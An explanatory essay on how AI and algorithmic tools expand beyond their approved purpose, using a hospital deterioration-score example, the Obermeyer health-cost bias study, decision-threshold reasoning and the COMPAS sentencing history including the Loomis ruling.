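# Scope Creep in AI Systems: From Narrow Assistance to Judgements About Human Life

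## What is scope creep in an AI system?

Scope creep in an AI system is the gradual expansion of its uses, or of the authority people give its output, beyond what someone first approved. A hospital might buy software to summarise medical notes and find two years later that the software influences who gets an intensive-care bed. This can happen without anyone lying or breaking a rule, and each extension can look small next to the one before.

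The phrase "scope creep" is common in project management, where it describes a project that keeps taking on work that was not in its plan. TechTarget, a business technology publisher, lists a poor initial outline first among the common causes. This applies fairly directly to AI, because it is hard to show that a system has gone beyond its role if nobody wrote the role down.

A system's written-down role is its intended purpose, the use for which people designed, tested and approved it. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's 'Intended Purpose' Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* traces the idea to EU product safety law. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines it as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, technical documents and sales material. Because sales material counts,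 a vendor that advertises a tool for a second job without testing it for that job has claimed a purpose it has no evidence for.

A general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, has no single purpose to outgrow because it will attempt most requests. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) usually treats a system's function and its intended purpose as the same thing, but warns that doing so requires care with language models. One way to avoid this difficulty is to approve uses instead of systems. In *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (2026), a company approves a particular use at a particular scope and, whenever the scope changes, checks which of the old evidence still applies.

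### Function creep

Scholars of surveillance and technology regulation use an older term, function creep. In *The concept of function creep*, Koops (2021) noticed that hundreds of publications a year used the term but that nobody had written a paper on what it meant. He defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

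In that definition, the "proper activity" is what the system is supposed to do, so there has to be some shared idea of its job. "Transformative" means the system now does something different in kind, not just more of the same. "Imperceptibly" means people experience a series of small adjustments and miss the change of kind. "Contestable" means people would have grounds to dispute the change if they recognised it.

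Systems change what they do all the time, and Koops's preprint, *The Concept of Function Creep*, distinguishes creep from ordinary innovation. It locates the problem partly in the change itself and partly in the failure to acknowledge it as a change that calls for discussion. Suppose a clinic announces that it will use its appointment records to predict who will miss a visit, tests the idea and invites objections. That is innovation, even if the idea is a bad one. But if the receptionists already have such a score for sending reminders, and they start giving the worst slots to patients who score badly, that is function creep. The new practice may turn out to be defensible, but the clinic has started penalising people based on a prediction without any discussion of whether it should.

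Scope creep, as defined above, is a little wider than function creep, because it includes growth in a system's authority even when its function stays the same. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, studied six state and county systems and argues that the idea of function creep also misses changes in a system's character. A welfare algorithm can keep its official purpose while shifting from helping claimants towards policing them. His test is who bears the consequences when the system wrongly flags someone. In Los Angeles County's homelessness prevention programme, the state bears them by design. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud placed them on claimants, and falsely accused tens of thousands of them. An auditor who had only a list of approved uses could miss this kind of shift.

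### Three movements

It helps to separate three movements that often occur together.

People can extend a system to a new use or a new population. Bøge and Lauritsen, in *Reassembling surveillance creep*, mention several forms of this, in which people use existing data in a different way, add functions to a system, or carry a technology from one sphere of society into another. For example, a clinic might start using a chest X-ray reader on children when its makers tested it only on adults. This extends the system to a new population, even if every doctor treats the output exactly as before.

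A system can also gain authority. A good way to measure this is by what happens if everyone ignores its output. If the system only informs or recommends, nothing happens until a person acts on the output. If it sets the default, the output takes effect unless someone objects. If it decides, staff routinely carry out the result, and anyone who ignores it departs from procedure. If it acts, the software carries out the result itself. Engineers have drawn up scales like this for decades; *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation for operating undersea equipment remotely. A more capable system need not have more authority. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers choose how much an AI agent (a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools) does without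 its user, and that they can keep even a very capable agent at a low level of autonomy.

This scale runs from decision support, where the output informs a person who still weighs the matter and decides, to delegation, where the output settles the question whether or not a person formally signs off. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, treats delegation as an operational decision that a team should record and be able to reverse, but in scope creep it tends to happen without a record.

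In either case, there may be a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve the output before it takes effect. That person may weigh the case or may just click. Their involvement doesn't change the system's purpose, which is why, the law firm Arthur Cox reports, it has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk under the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines.

The remaining movement runs from questions of fact to questions of value. "Will this patient's kidneys fail by Thursday?" has an answer, and on Thursday the doctors will have it. "Should she have the bed, or should the man across the ward?" calls for a value-laden judgement, one that facts alone cannot settle because it depends on what matters and how much. (Values get into predictions too, through the choice of what to predict and when to act on it.)

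### One hospital tool, four jobs

A hospital might buy a tool that condenses forty pages of notes into one page for the doctor on the night shift. If the summary leaves out a penicillin allergy, the tool has made a mistake about something already on record, and several people can catch it. The doctor can open the full notes, the pharmacist has the allergy on file, the nurse asks before giving the drug, and the patient may well speak up.

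Next the hospital switches on a feature that flags patients at risk of deteriorating within a day. The output is now a prediction, so staff cannot confirm it by checking the notes. A nurse can examine a flagged patient, but someone who looks well may still collapse hours later. If doctors treat a flagged patient and he stays well, they cannot tell whether the treatment worked or the flag was wrong. Staff discover that the tool has missed a patient only when that patient gets worse. Individual errors are now hard to see from the bedside. Whoever keeps the statistics is best placed to notice a pattern, but the hospital may not have given anyone that job.

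The flags soon outnumber the staff who can respond, so the hospital sorts them by score. The tool's prediction for each patient hasn't changed, but a patient's place in the queue also depends on everyone else's score. A doctor who knows her own six patients well cannot tell whether one of them should be fourth or ninth. Only someone who knows all the patients could spot a mistake in the order, and the hospital introduced the list because nobody had time to get to know them all. The tool now also has more authority, because the response team starts at the top of the list and the patients at the bottom wait unless somebody speaks up for them.

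Suppose a hospital has software that ranks patients by how likely they are to deteriorate. One night, two patients need the last intensive-care bed, and the staff give it to the one ranked higher, perhaps because a protocol requires it, or perhaps because it has become a habit and a consultant signs the form. The software may be identical to what it was the week before, but the hospital is now using it to decide who should have the bed. The patient at greatest risk may be the one whom intensive care can help least. The bed could go to the patient with the most to gain from it, the one with the most years ahead, or whoever came first, and no amount of data from past patients can show which of these is right.

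Hardly anyone can notice an error at this point. The patient who doesn't get the bed may die, and the doctors will never see what would have happened if he had got it. His family may not know that a list exists. A statistician who audits the tool may find its predictions as accurate as ever, because any mistake lies in what the hospital used them for.

Defenders of the tool reasonably reply that somebody has to choose, and that the alternative is a tired doctor at four in the morning with half the information. A ranking applies one rule to every patient and leaves a record that others can inspect.

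It is, however, an argument for having some rule, and somebody still has to choose which one. The staff at this hospital inherited theirs from a tool for predicting deterioration, without anyone choosing it.

The law partly addresses cases like this. Ferrario explains that the AI Act's recitals treat a high-risk system as a new system that should have a new assessment when its intended purpose changes. In his own example, the software changes but its purpose doesn't. An emergency department uses a certified triage tool when an outbreak hits older patients hard. The provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, and the hospital's engineers make their own changes. The provider insists that it is still the same system because its accuracy is stable, but many clinicians no longer believe this. The change in the invented hospital is easier to miss because the software stayed the same,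 so no update prompted a review.

### Why narrow help is usually acceptable

Most uses of AI never involve a decision like who gets the last hospital bed. Many of them are little cause for concern because someone can check the answer and undo the damage if it is wrong, and a person is still responsible for the result. An AI summary of a patient's notes meets all these conditions as long as the doctor keeps reading the notes.

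In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) break tasks down along similar lines. They distinguish between how easily the outcome can be verified, how far it can be reversed, how severe a failure would be, and how much success depends on preference. A mathematical proof is easy to verify. A draft email is easier to take back than a sent one. Designing a logo is highly subjective, so they would have a person specify the values and give feedback during the work.

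Because these characteristics are separate, narrowness alone does not make a tool safe. A program that calculates doses for an infusion pump has one well-defined task, but a misplaced decimal point can kill someone. A chatbot that will talk about any film ever made is far broader and can do little harm. Breadth still matters because testers can cover only part of what a broad system might do. The dose calculator can be tested thoroughly because there is a correct dose to compare its answer with. The decision about the bed has no such correct answer, even though it may be irreversible and a life depends on it.

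### Is creep the exception or the rule?

All of this assumes that a system has a proper role and sometimes strays from it. Kornweitz disputes this in *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute. He argues that people build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, and that the ability to take on new functions is a core feature. A system that controls workers' access to a site can later track their attendance or detect whether they are wearing face masks. He calls function creep the "modus operandi" of such systems, and thinks that calling it an exception gives the people in charge too much credit, because it implies that they normally have things under control. Prins (2011), in *Function creep*, had already called it an inherent feature of innovation, though one with risks for privacy.

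In Kornweitz's main case, the software gained no new function. The UN World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on people who receive food aid, announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data analytics company with ties to the intelligence sector. Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and retaliate. The Programme said that Palantir had no access to the personal data. The workers were in danger because people could imagine the data being used this way, whether or not anyone intended it.

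He is surely right that repurposing is common and often welcome. In one of his own examples, researchers used a health risk algorithm in a way its makers had not planned, and so exposed its racial bias. But frequency is a weaker objection to Koops than it looks, because Koops's definition requires a change of kind that people fail to recognise and discuss, and such changes can be common. If anything, routine repurposing makes it more urgent to record what a system was for, since without that record nobody can tell when a change in its purpose needs discussing. The Syrian case also stretches the term a long way, because if an imagined use counts as creep, it is hard to name a system that is free of it.

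Kornweitz also argues that dominant interests usually decide what counts as a system's purpose, and this point is harder to answer. A definition of scope creep that starts from what someone first approved inherits whatever was wrong with the approval. Michigan's fraud detection system did its damage while doing the job the state had given it. A system can stay within its scope for years and still be unjust, and the people it harms may have had no say in setting that scope.

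## Why is accuracy on a narrow task not enough for a judgement about someone's life?

Hospital software that predicts which patients will deteriorate, however accurate, cannot settle who should get the last intensive-care bed. Someone must still choose what the system predicts, how high a score must be before staff act, and how to weigh one patient's benefit against another's. These choices depend on values, and people often make them while building or installing the system, when it still looks like a forecasting tool.

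### What the system predicts

Hospital databases have no column for "need", so developers have to use a proxy from the records. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system predicts in place of the thing people care about.

The best-known example is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), which studied a large American academic hospital. The hospital ran a programme for patients with complex illnesses, with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places were expensive, so it used a commercial algorithm to pick out candidates. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. If a patient scored above the 55th, the hospital asked their doctor to consider enrolling them. By industry estimates, American health systems applied tools of this general type to about 200 million people a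 year.

Unlike most outsiders, the researchers could see the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the target its makers had trained it to predict, and the patients' later health. They compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. At the same score, the Black patients were considerably sicker. At the 97th percentile of scores, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for the White patients.

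The algorithm, which did not use race, predicted each patient's total medical spending in the coming year about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer access to care, mistrust and discrimination are likely reasons. A model that forecast spending accurately was therefore bound to understate how ill Black patients were. An auditor who checked only how well the tool predicted spending would have approved it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that the tool would also have passed conventional validity tests, since cost is a reliable and well-measured quantity.

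The researchers then trained three models of their own in the same way, changing only the target. The table shows who scored in the top 3% under each model, and what share of the hospital's total costs and chronic illness those patients accounted for.

| What the model predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
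| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own target and reasonably well on the others, but the Black share of the group nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. Someone comparing the models on performance alone might not see how much the choice matters. In a separate simulation, the researchers took the original algorithm's list and replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. That raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation shows an ideal correction, not the result of any model they built.

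The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. These past results don't show how current versions of such products behave.

Part of the problem was factual. People used cost to measure illness, and it measured illness badly for one group. Better measurement can fix that. But choosing between the rows of the table also means deciding what the programme is for. A health system that mainly wants to prevent expensive emergencies has a reason to predict avoidable costs, and one that wants to look after the sickest has a reason to predict illness. Obermeyer and colleagues think a developer could defend any of the three targets as a measure of who is likely to benefit, and they call the choice of target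 perhaps the most important single decision in building such an algorithm.

They were also fortunate that the hospital had good records of illness. Kernahan, Bartels and colleagues looked at what developers do when the right target is missing, in *Burying the Lead* (2025). They searched for papers published between January 2023 and June 2024 on decision-support tools that read the free text in health records, and found ten that described how developers had built one. In three, the target did not match the clinical goal.

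One team wanted to sort referrals to ear, nose and throat specialists by the hospital's official priority criteria, but trained its model on past decisions that had not always followed them. Another wanted to catch depression that doctors miss in cancer patients, but used records that didn't distinguish missed cases from patients without depression. The third team wanted to match people with lower back pain to the best treatment, but its data showed only which treatment each patient was referred for, not whether the treatment had worked.

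All three teams discussed the problem in their papers. They carried on because better data did not exist or would have taken too much work, and because they could still reach other goals, such as speeding up triage or showing that an extra source of data improved the predictions. Kernahan and colleagues found that the summaries left out the caveats. The abstract of the back pain paper contains the phrase "suggesting optimal treatments", although the model predicts only where clinicians tend to send people. This is itself a kind of scope creep, and it happened before any hospital had bought the tool. Ten papers are far too few to show how common this is, as Kernahan and colleagues acknowledge.

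### The score at which someone acts

Suppose the developers have found the right target and the model is well calibrated, meaning that of all the patients to whom it gives a 20% risk of deteriorating, 20% do deteriorate. An emergency doctor seeing one of these patients must either keep the patient overnight or send them home. To use the 20% to make that choice, she needs a decision threshold, the score above which a prediction triggers an action.

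There are two ways for her to be wrong. She can miss a patient who goes home and deteriorates, or she can raise a false alarm and keep a patient who would have been fine. Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm, where "cost" covers everything anyone cares about, including pain, fear, death, money and the bed that someone else needed. If p is the probability that the patient will deteriorate, sending her home has an expected cost of p × M, and keeping her has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F. Keeping her is the better choice when

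p × M > (1 − p) × F

Collecting the terms in p gives p × (F + M) > F, so the threshold is

p* = F / (F + M)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is nine times worse, it is 0.1. The patient with a 20% risk goes home under the first threshold and stays under the second, even though the model's prediction for her is the same.

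Suppose a doctor has a hundred patients, each with a 20% chance of deteriorating. If the doctor keeps them all in hospital overnight, about 80 stay unnecessarily. If the doctor sends them all home, about 20 deteriorate there. Keeping them makes sense only if one patient deteriorating at home is worse than four patients spending an unnecessary night in hospital. More data on these patients could make the 20% estimate more accurate, but it could not show how many unnecessary nights are as bad as one patient deteriorating at home.

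The formula can also be used in reverse: a threshold of p* implies that a miss is (1 − p*)/p* times as bad as a false alarm. A hospital that acts at 5% is therefore treating a miss as 19 times as bad, even if the 5% was the vendor's default and nobody at the hospital has thought about it. A cut-off such as the 97th percentile in the care programme is harder to interpret, because it fixes how many patients get in rather than how ill they must be. If the programme loses half its places, the cut-off rises, and the hospital starts to act as if missing a patient mattered less.

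Philosophers of science call the general point the argument from inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. He thought we should demand stronger evidence that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses at all. They can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever must act.

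Vendors who say that their tool only provides a score and that the clinician makes the decision are relying on much the same division of labour. This division is reasonable, and it favours tools that show the doctor a number over tools that show her a red flag, since someone has already chosen the threshold for the flag. But it doesn't remove all value judgements from the prediction. Heather Douglas argued in 2000 that scientists also risk error earlier, when they characterise their evidence, for example when they decide whether an ambiguous slide of rat liver shows a tumour. The developers of the depression tool faced a similar choice over cancer patients who had no diagnosis either way. Counting them as not depressed makes the model more likely to miss people like them, and a doctor who sees only the final percentage cannot correct for that.

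Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, applied the same reasoning to language models, using 15,000 questions, half of which the models should refuse, for instance because they rest on a false premise. Here the risky act is answering. A correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses L points, where L reflects how much harm the error could do. Refusing a question that has an answer loses C points. A model should therefore answer only if its probability of being right is at least (L − C)/(1 + L). With C at 2, the value the researchers mainly used, a model needs to be at least 70% confident when an error loses 9 points and 97% confident when it loses 99.

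In a test of twenty models with extended reasoning switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, against 61% for the older GPT-5. But it refused only 62% of the questions that called for a refusal, against 80% for GPT-5, and its overall utility score was slightly lower, at 0.730 against 0.735. That gap is small enough to ignore, but Gemini 3.6 Flash provides clearer evidence. It answered only 62% of the answerable questions correctly yet had the highest utility of all, 0.823, largely because it held back more often when a mistake would have had serious consequences.

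Lei and colleagues set a value of L for every question in the benchmark by having language models judge which errors would do the most and the least harm, then comparing a selection with human judgements. So the values of L that define a good decision in this test came mostly from other models. A user of a general-purpose model can also shift the threshold by writing "if in doubt, admit the patient" in the prompt. Harvard Medical School's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* lists prompting, design and deployment among the ways values shape medical AI.

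### Whose benefit counts, and for how much

The threshold formula applies to one patient at a time, but patients can compete for the same intensive-care bed. Suppose three patients need one bed, and the hospital somehow has perfect predictions for each.

| Patient | Age | Survival without the bed | Survival with the bed | Years ahead if they survive | Gain in chance of survival | Expected life-years gained |
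|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 74 | 20% | 80% | 8 | 60 points | 4.8 |
| Maria | 52 | 5% | 35% | 20 | 30 points | 6 |
| Daniel | 30 | 70% | 90% | 50 | 20 points | 10 |

If the aim is to save as many lives as possible, the bed goes to Ruth, because it raises her chance of survival the most. Maria comes next and Daniel last. If the aim is to save as many years of life as possible, Daniel comes first, then Maria, then Ruth. If the aim is to help whoever is worst off, meaning whoever is most likely to die without the bed, Maria comes first, then Ruth, then Daniel.

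Each of the three aims is defensible. Counting lives gives each person equal weight, but it ignores that Daniel could lose fifty years and Ruth eight. Counting life-years includes that difference, but it puts old people at a disadvantage, along with anyone whose life expectancy is already shorter because of disability or poverty, even if every measurement is perfect. Helping the worst off responds to the greatest danger, but it gives the bed to someone who will probably die anyway. "Worst off" is also ambiguous. If it means the person who has lived the fewest years so far, Daniel moves from last place to first.

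The deterioration software ranks patients by risk, so it would put Maria first, in line with one version of the worst-off principle. A language model will also rank the three patients if asked, though perhaps nobody chose the principle behind its ranking.

Accuracy still matters a great deal once a hospital has settled on a principle. If Daniel's gain were actually 10 points rather than 20, he would stand to gain 5 life-years, fewer than Maria. A hospital committed to maximising life-years would be right to pay for a model accurate enough to detect that difference. A hospital could also combine principles, say by counting lives first and using life-years to break ties, but it would then have to choose how to combine them. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (2023) argues more generally that optimisation, which people often present as objective, depends on normative commitments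 of this sort.

People also have to decide how a system's mistakes should fall on different groups. Suppose a tool flags patients in two districts, and in both, 60% of flagged patients deteriorate, compared with 10% of the rest. This seems fair, since a flag indicates the same risk in both districts, but the mistakes are distributed unevenly. Illness is more common in the first district, where the tool flags 50 of every 100 patients, including 20 of the 65 who stay well, or 31%. In the second district, it flags 20 of every 100, including 8 of the 80 who stay well, or 10%. A healthy person in the first district is therefore about three times as likely to get a false alarm. But the tool misses 40% of the patients who deteriorate in the second district and only 14% in the first.

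People in a district that a system flags more often may be glad of the extra attention if a flag brings a visit from a nurse, but they have a serious complaint if it brings detention. A well-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica objected that its error rates differed by race, and Northpointe, the company behind it, replied that its scores meant the same for every group. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) explains that both kinds of equality cannot hold at once except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or groups that do not differ in how often the outcome occurs. Outside those cases, somebody has to decide which kind matters more.

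### Predicting an outcome and changing it

The table of patients included a column for how much the bed would help each patient, which most risk models can't estimate. A deterioration tool estimates roughly how likely a patient is to get worse under the care that similar patients usually receive. The benefit of the bed is a causal question, which is harder to answer because nobody ever observes the same patient both with the bed and without it.

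This gap is a large part of the case that *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, 2023) makes against predictive optimisation, its term for using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making decisions about that person based on the prediction. Vendors sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. The paper argues that a recurring set of flaws undermines all three claims and that better technology will rarely remove them. One flaw is the mismatch between what a system predicts and what people care about, as with cost and need. Another is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. The paper concludes that people should regard any such system as illegitimate by default until its developer explains how it avoids these flaws.

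Bail is one example. Suppose a model gives a defendant a 30% chance of missing his court date. The judge could detain him, or the court could send him a reminder or pay his bus fare. To choose well, the judge needs to know how each option would change that risk and how else it would affect the defendant. Detention ensures he appears, but he may lose his job. A reminder might work nearly as well and cost almost nothing. However accurate it is, the risk score contains neither kind of information.

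The same gap affects the threshold. The formula above assumed that keeping a patient in hospital prevents the harm completely. If it prevents only a fraction e of the harm, the threshold becomes

p* = F / (F + e × M)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm but an overnight stay prevents only a third of the harm, the threshold p* rises from 0.1 to 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. The doctor, who was going to keep the patient with a 20% risk, should now send that patient home, even though the prediction and everyone's values are the same as before. So a doctor who knows the exact risk can still make the wrong decision without knowing how much an overnight stay helps.

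Health systems usually deal with this by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that programmes like the one they studied rest on this assumption, and they note that policymakers in many other fields make similar ones. The assumption is convenient because it turns a causal question into a prediction, but it fails for the three patients above, because Maria is in the most danger and gains half as much as Ruth.

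Presuming that predictive optimisation is illegitimate seems too strong for some uses. If a clinic predicts who will forget an appointment and phones them the day before, the call costs little and is unlikely to hurt anyone, and the clinic can easily find out whether it works. Predictive optimisation is much harder to defend when the intervention is coercive or scarce, or when nobody has measured its effects. The later journal version of *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024), which draws on a review of 387 reports, articles and other documents, claims that predictive optimisation fails "on its own terms", whereas the draft called it presumptively illegitimate. I think the newer wording is easier to test, because a developer could answer it by showing that the system had improved the outcomes it was supposed to improve.

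 The claim of illegitimacy leaves less room for an answer of that sort.

There is also some tension between the critics and Obermeyer's team, who wrote that biases from a badly chosen target are fixable. The 84% reduction supports the team. But it came from changing what the model predicted, which took medical knowledge and a cooperative manufacturer, and the new target still measured a mixture of illness and cost. How much each patient would gain from the programme remained an assumption.

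### The comparison with human deciders

Defenders of these systems can reply that people use proxies and thresholds too. A triage nurse who judges how ill a man is by how loudly he complains is using a proxy. A doctor who sends home everyone who is "probably fine" is using a threshold, and it may change in the week after she misses a heart attack. She has never written down how many unnecessary overnight stays she would accept to avoid one missed heart attack, and she might be unable to say if asked. A model at least has a target that an auditor can look up and a cut-off that a committee can change.

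The care programme offers some support for this. Doctors there could use their judgement about whom to enrol, and 19.2% of the patients who joined were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the study's test. Picking those with the worst predicted health among patients with similar scores would have produced 26.9%. So changing the target would have raised the share of Black patients far more than the doctors did. We can't tell from this whom the doctors would have chosen without seeing a score. Whether algorithms make better decisions than people such as judges is a separate empirical question.

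All four critics of predictive optimisation later co-wrote, with others, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which offers a fair way to make the comparison. The paper treats the introduction of a predictive system as a change of policy, to be evaluated against how the institution would make its decisions without the system. By that standard, a tool with a flawed proxy might still improve on the process it replaces, and a very accurate tool might not.

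The defenders' reply is weaker when nobody has made the system's choices explicit. If a hospital calls a forecast of spending a "need score" and leaves the cut-off at the vendor's default, its staff know no more about the values behind their decisions than they would if a doctor were guessing. A badly chosen target also affects patients at every hospital that buys the product, whereas a consultant who undervalues elderly patients does so only on her own ward, and the consultant next door may disagree with her. Defenders can fairly say that a uniform mistake is easier to find and correct than many separate ones, but finding the one in the care programme took a research team with access to data that companies usually keep to themselves.

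## How does a tool's role expand without anyone deciding that it should?

The hospital gave its last bed to whoever was at the top of a list, but it had never held a meeting about letting software allocate beds. It got there in small steps, each of which a manager could have defended. The same few causes expand a tool's role in courts, welfare offices and private conversations with a chatbot. Most of them make it easier to put the tool to its next use than to make a new decision about it.

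### Five causes

A tool's role often starts to expand because its stated purpose is vague. If a contract describes a tool as "supporting clinical decisions", that covers both reminding doctors about allergies and choosing who gets a bed, so a manager can move the tool from one to the other without breaking any rule. Vendors have a commercial reason to write broad descriptions, which appeal to more departments. In 2024 equivant, which sells risk assessments to American corrections agencies, advertised one of them as configurable to "support every aspect of your decision-making process", a description that would cover almost any use.

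Staff also reuse a tool because it is already there. It is paid for, the security team has checked it and everyone has a password, while a tool built for the new job would need a budget and a year of procurement. So people compare the old tool with having nothing. It may well be better than nothing, but they can easily forget to ask whether the evidence from the first job applies to the second. New York began testing COMPAS, a score that predicts reoffending, on people on probation in 2001. ProPublica's 2016 investigation *Machine Bias* reported that the state published no comprehensive evaluation until 2012, and that a spokeswoman said the study had only tested whether the tool suited New York's probation population. Judges in nearly all the state's counties were by then receiving the scores at sentencing too.

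Trust earned on easier tasks spreads to harder ones. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) interviewed 16 people in the United States who worked in medicine, law, journalism or the public sector, or closely with people who did. In all four fields, people described warming to AI tools as they saw more of them, especially if their employer had adopted one. A doctor who has seen two hundred good summaries has strong grounds to trust the next one but almost none to trust the same product's ranking of patients, and experience is unlikely to correct her because errors in a ranking are so hard to see. The interviews were about the choice to use AI at all, not the growth of its role. They also contain evidence against any automatic spread of trust, since a legal researcher said it had become "a little shameful" even to use ChatGPT for legal work.

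A growing workload can make an optional tool indispensable. A caseworker might read twelve benefit files in an eight-hour day, spending forty minutes on each. Her office then buys software that flags suspicious claims. She works faster with it, so her manager raises her load to forty files a day, which leaves twelve minutes for each. Nobody has told her to follow the flags, but she no longer has time to check them properly, and the office would have to hire three more caseworkers if it stopped using the software.

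By this stage the output has usually become the default, which staff can accept with a click but must write a paragraph of reasons to reject. A judge also risks more blame for releasing someone than for imprisoning him. If she releases a man with a high risk score and he attacks someone, the score is in the file, but nobody will find out if she imprisons a man who would never have offended again. A cautious official may therefore follow a score she doubts, even without automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it. Managers can strengthen the default by setting staff targets around it, as a large American health insurer is alleged to have done with its algorithm.

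### How COMPAS reached the courtroom

Northpointe designed COMPAS for corrections staff. In a user guide, Northpointe (2011) described agencies using it to inform the placement, supervision and case management of offenders. A COMPAS report rates a person's risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently, each from one to ten. It separately assesses needs such as work, housing and help with addiction. A probation officer with sixty people to supervise and eight places on a treatment programme could use the report to help decide who gets a place.

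Tim Brennan, who created the score, testified in 2013 that he had not designed it for sentencing. ProPublica reported that he had wanted "to stay away from the courts" because he was interested in reducing crime rather than in punishment, but that he "gradually softened" as he realised how many decisions courts made. His company, Northpointe, also shifted its marketing toward sentencing. Its white paper *Connecting the Dots* (2015) is about supporting sentencing decisions and lists courts first among interested institutions.

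Wisconsin's Department of Corrections adopted COMPAS statewide in 2012 and attached the scores to the presentence report, which judges already received for background on a convicted person. That year Jared Hoy, a corrections official, described the system as a "giant correctional pinball machine" in which officers could use the scores at every "decision point".

The expansion of COMPAS's role was partly deliberate. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's majority opinion on the use of COMPAS at sentencing, Bradley (2016) recounts that only probation and parole departments used risk tools at first, and that several state legislatures later required sentencing judges to have them. Kentucky's lawmakers, for example, openly decided that judges must consider the results. But requiring judges to consider a score doesn't settle how much weight they give it, and that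 weight can grow without anyone voting on it.

Supporters had good reasons for bringing the scores to court. Bradley wrote that judges had often chosen treatment and the length of supervision by intuition, and the American Bar Association worried that locking up low-risk offenders with high-risk ones makes the low-risk offenders more likely to reoffend. Virginia introduced a risk tool for sentencing nonviolent felons in 2002, and in 2014 judges who used it sent nearly half of those defendants to alternatives to prison. ProPublica also reported that the growth of Virginia's prison population slowed from 31% in one decade to 5% since 2005, though the tool may not be the reason.

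A sentence has purposes that COMPAS does not address. Bradley listed the usual four as deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and segregation, which means keeping the offender away from the public. COMPAS estimates risk and identifies treatment needs, but its scores have no bearing on how much punishment a theft deserves. A judge who lengthens a sentence because of a high score is deciding that partly on the basis of a forecast.

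Paul Zilly's case gives an unusually direct measure of how much a COMPAS score can affect a sentence. Zilly had stolen a push lawnmower and some tools, and in February 2013 the prosecutor and his lawyer agreed on a year in county jail. The judge, James Babler, looked at Zilly's COMPAS results, called them "about as bad as it could be", threw out the deal and imposed two years in state prison. After Brennan testified on appeal, Babler cut the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have given that in the first place without COMPAS, so by his account the score had probably added six months.

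### What the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed and forbade

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three risks. His presentence report carried a warning that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone should go to prison or how severe a sentence should be. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

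Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. He argued that the score violated his right to due process because Northpointe kept its formula secret, because a prediction about a group is not an individual sentence, and because the formula used his sex. In July 2016 the court ruled against him without dissent but set limits for future cases.

| A judge may use the score, as one factor among others, to | A judge may not use the score to |
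|---|---|
| divert low-risk offenders from prison to an alternative | determine whether an offender goes to prison |
| assess whether an offender is safe to supervise in the community | settle that question as the determinative factor |
| set the terms of probation and supervision, and the response to violations | determine how severe a sentence is |

The two columns are harder to keep apart than they look. If a judge diverts offenders with low scores from prison but not otherwise similar offenders with high scores, the score has determined who goes to prison. A judge who concludes, partly from a score, that a man is unsafe in the community has in practice gone a long way towards deciding to imprison him. The court responded by requiring judges to explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

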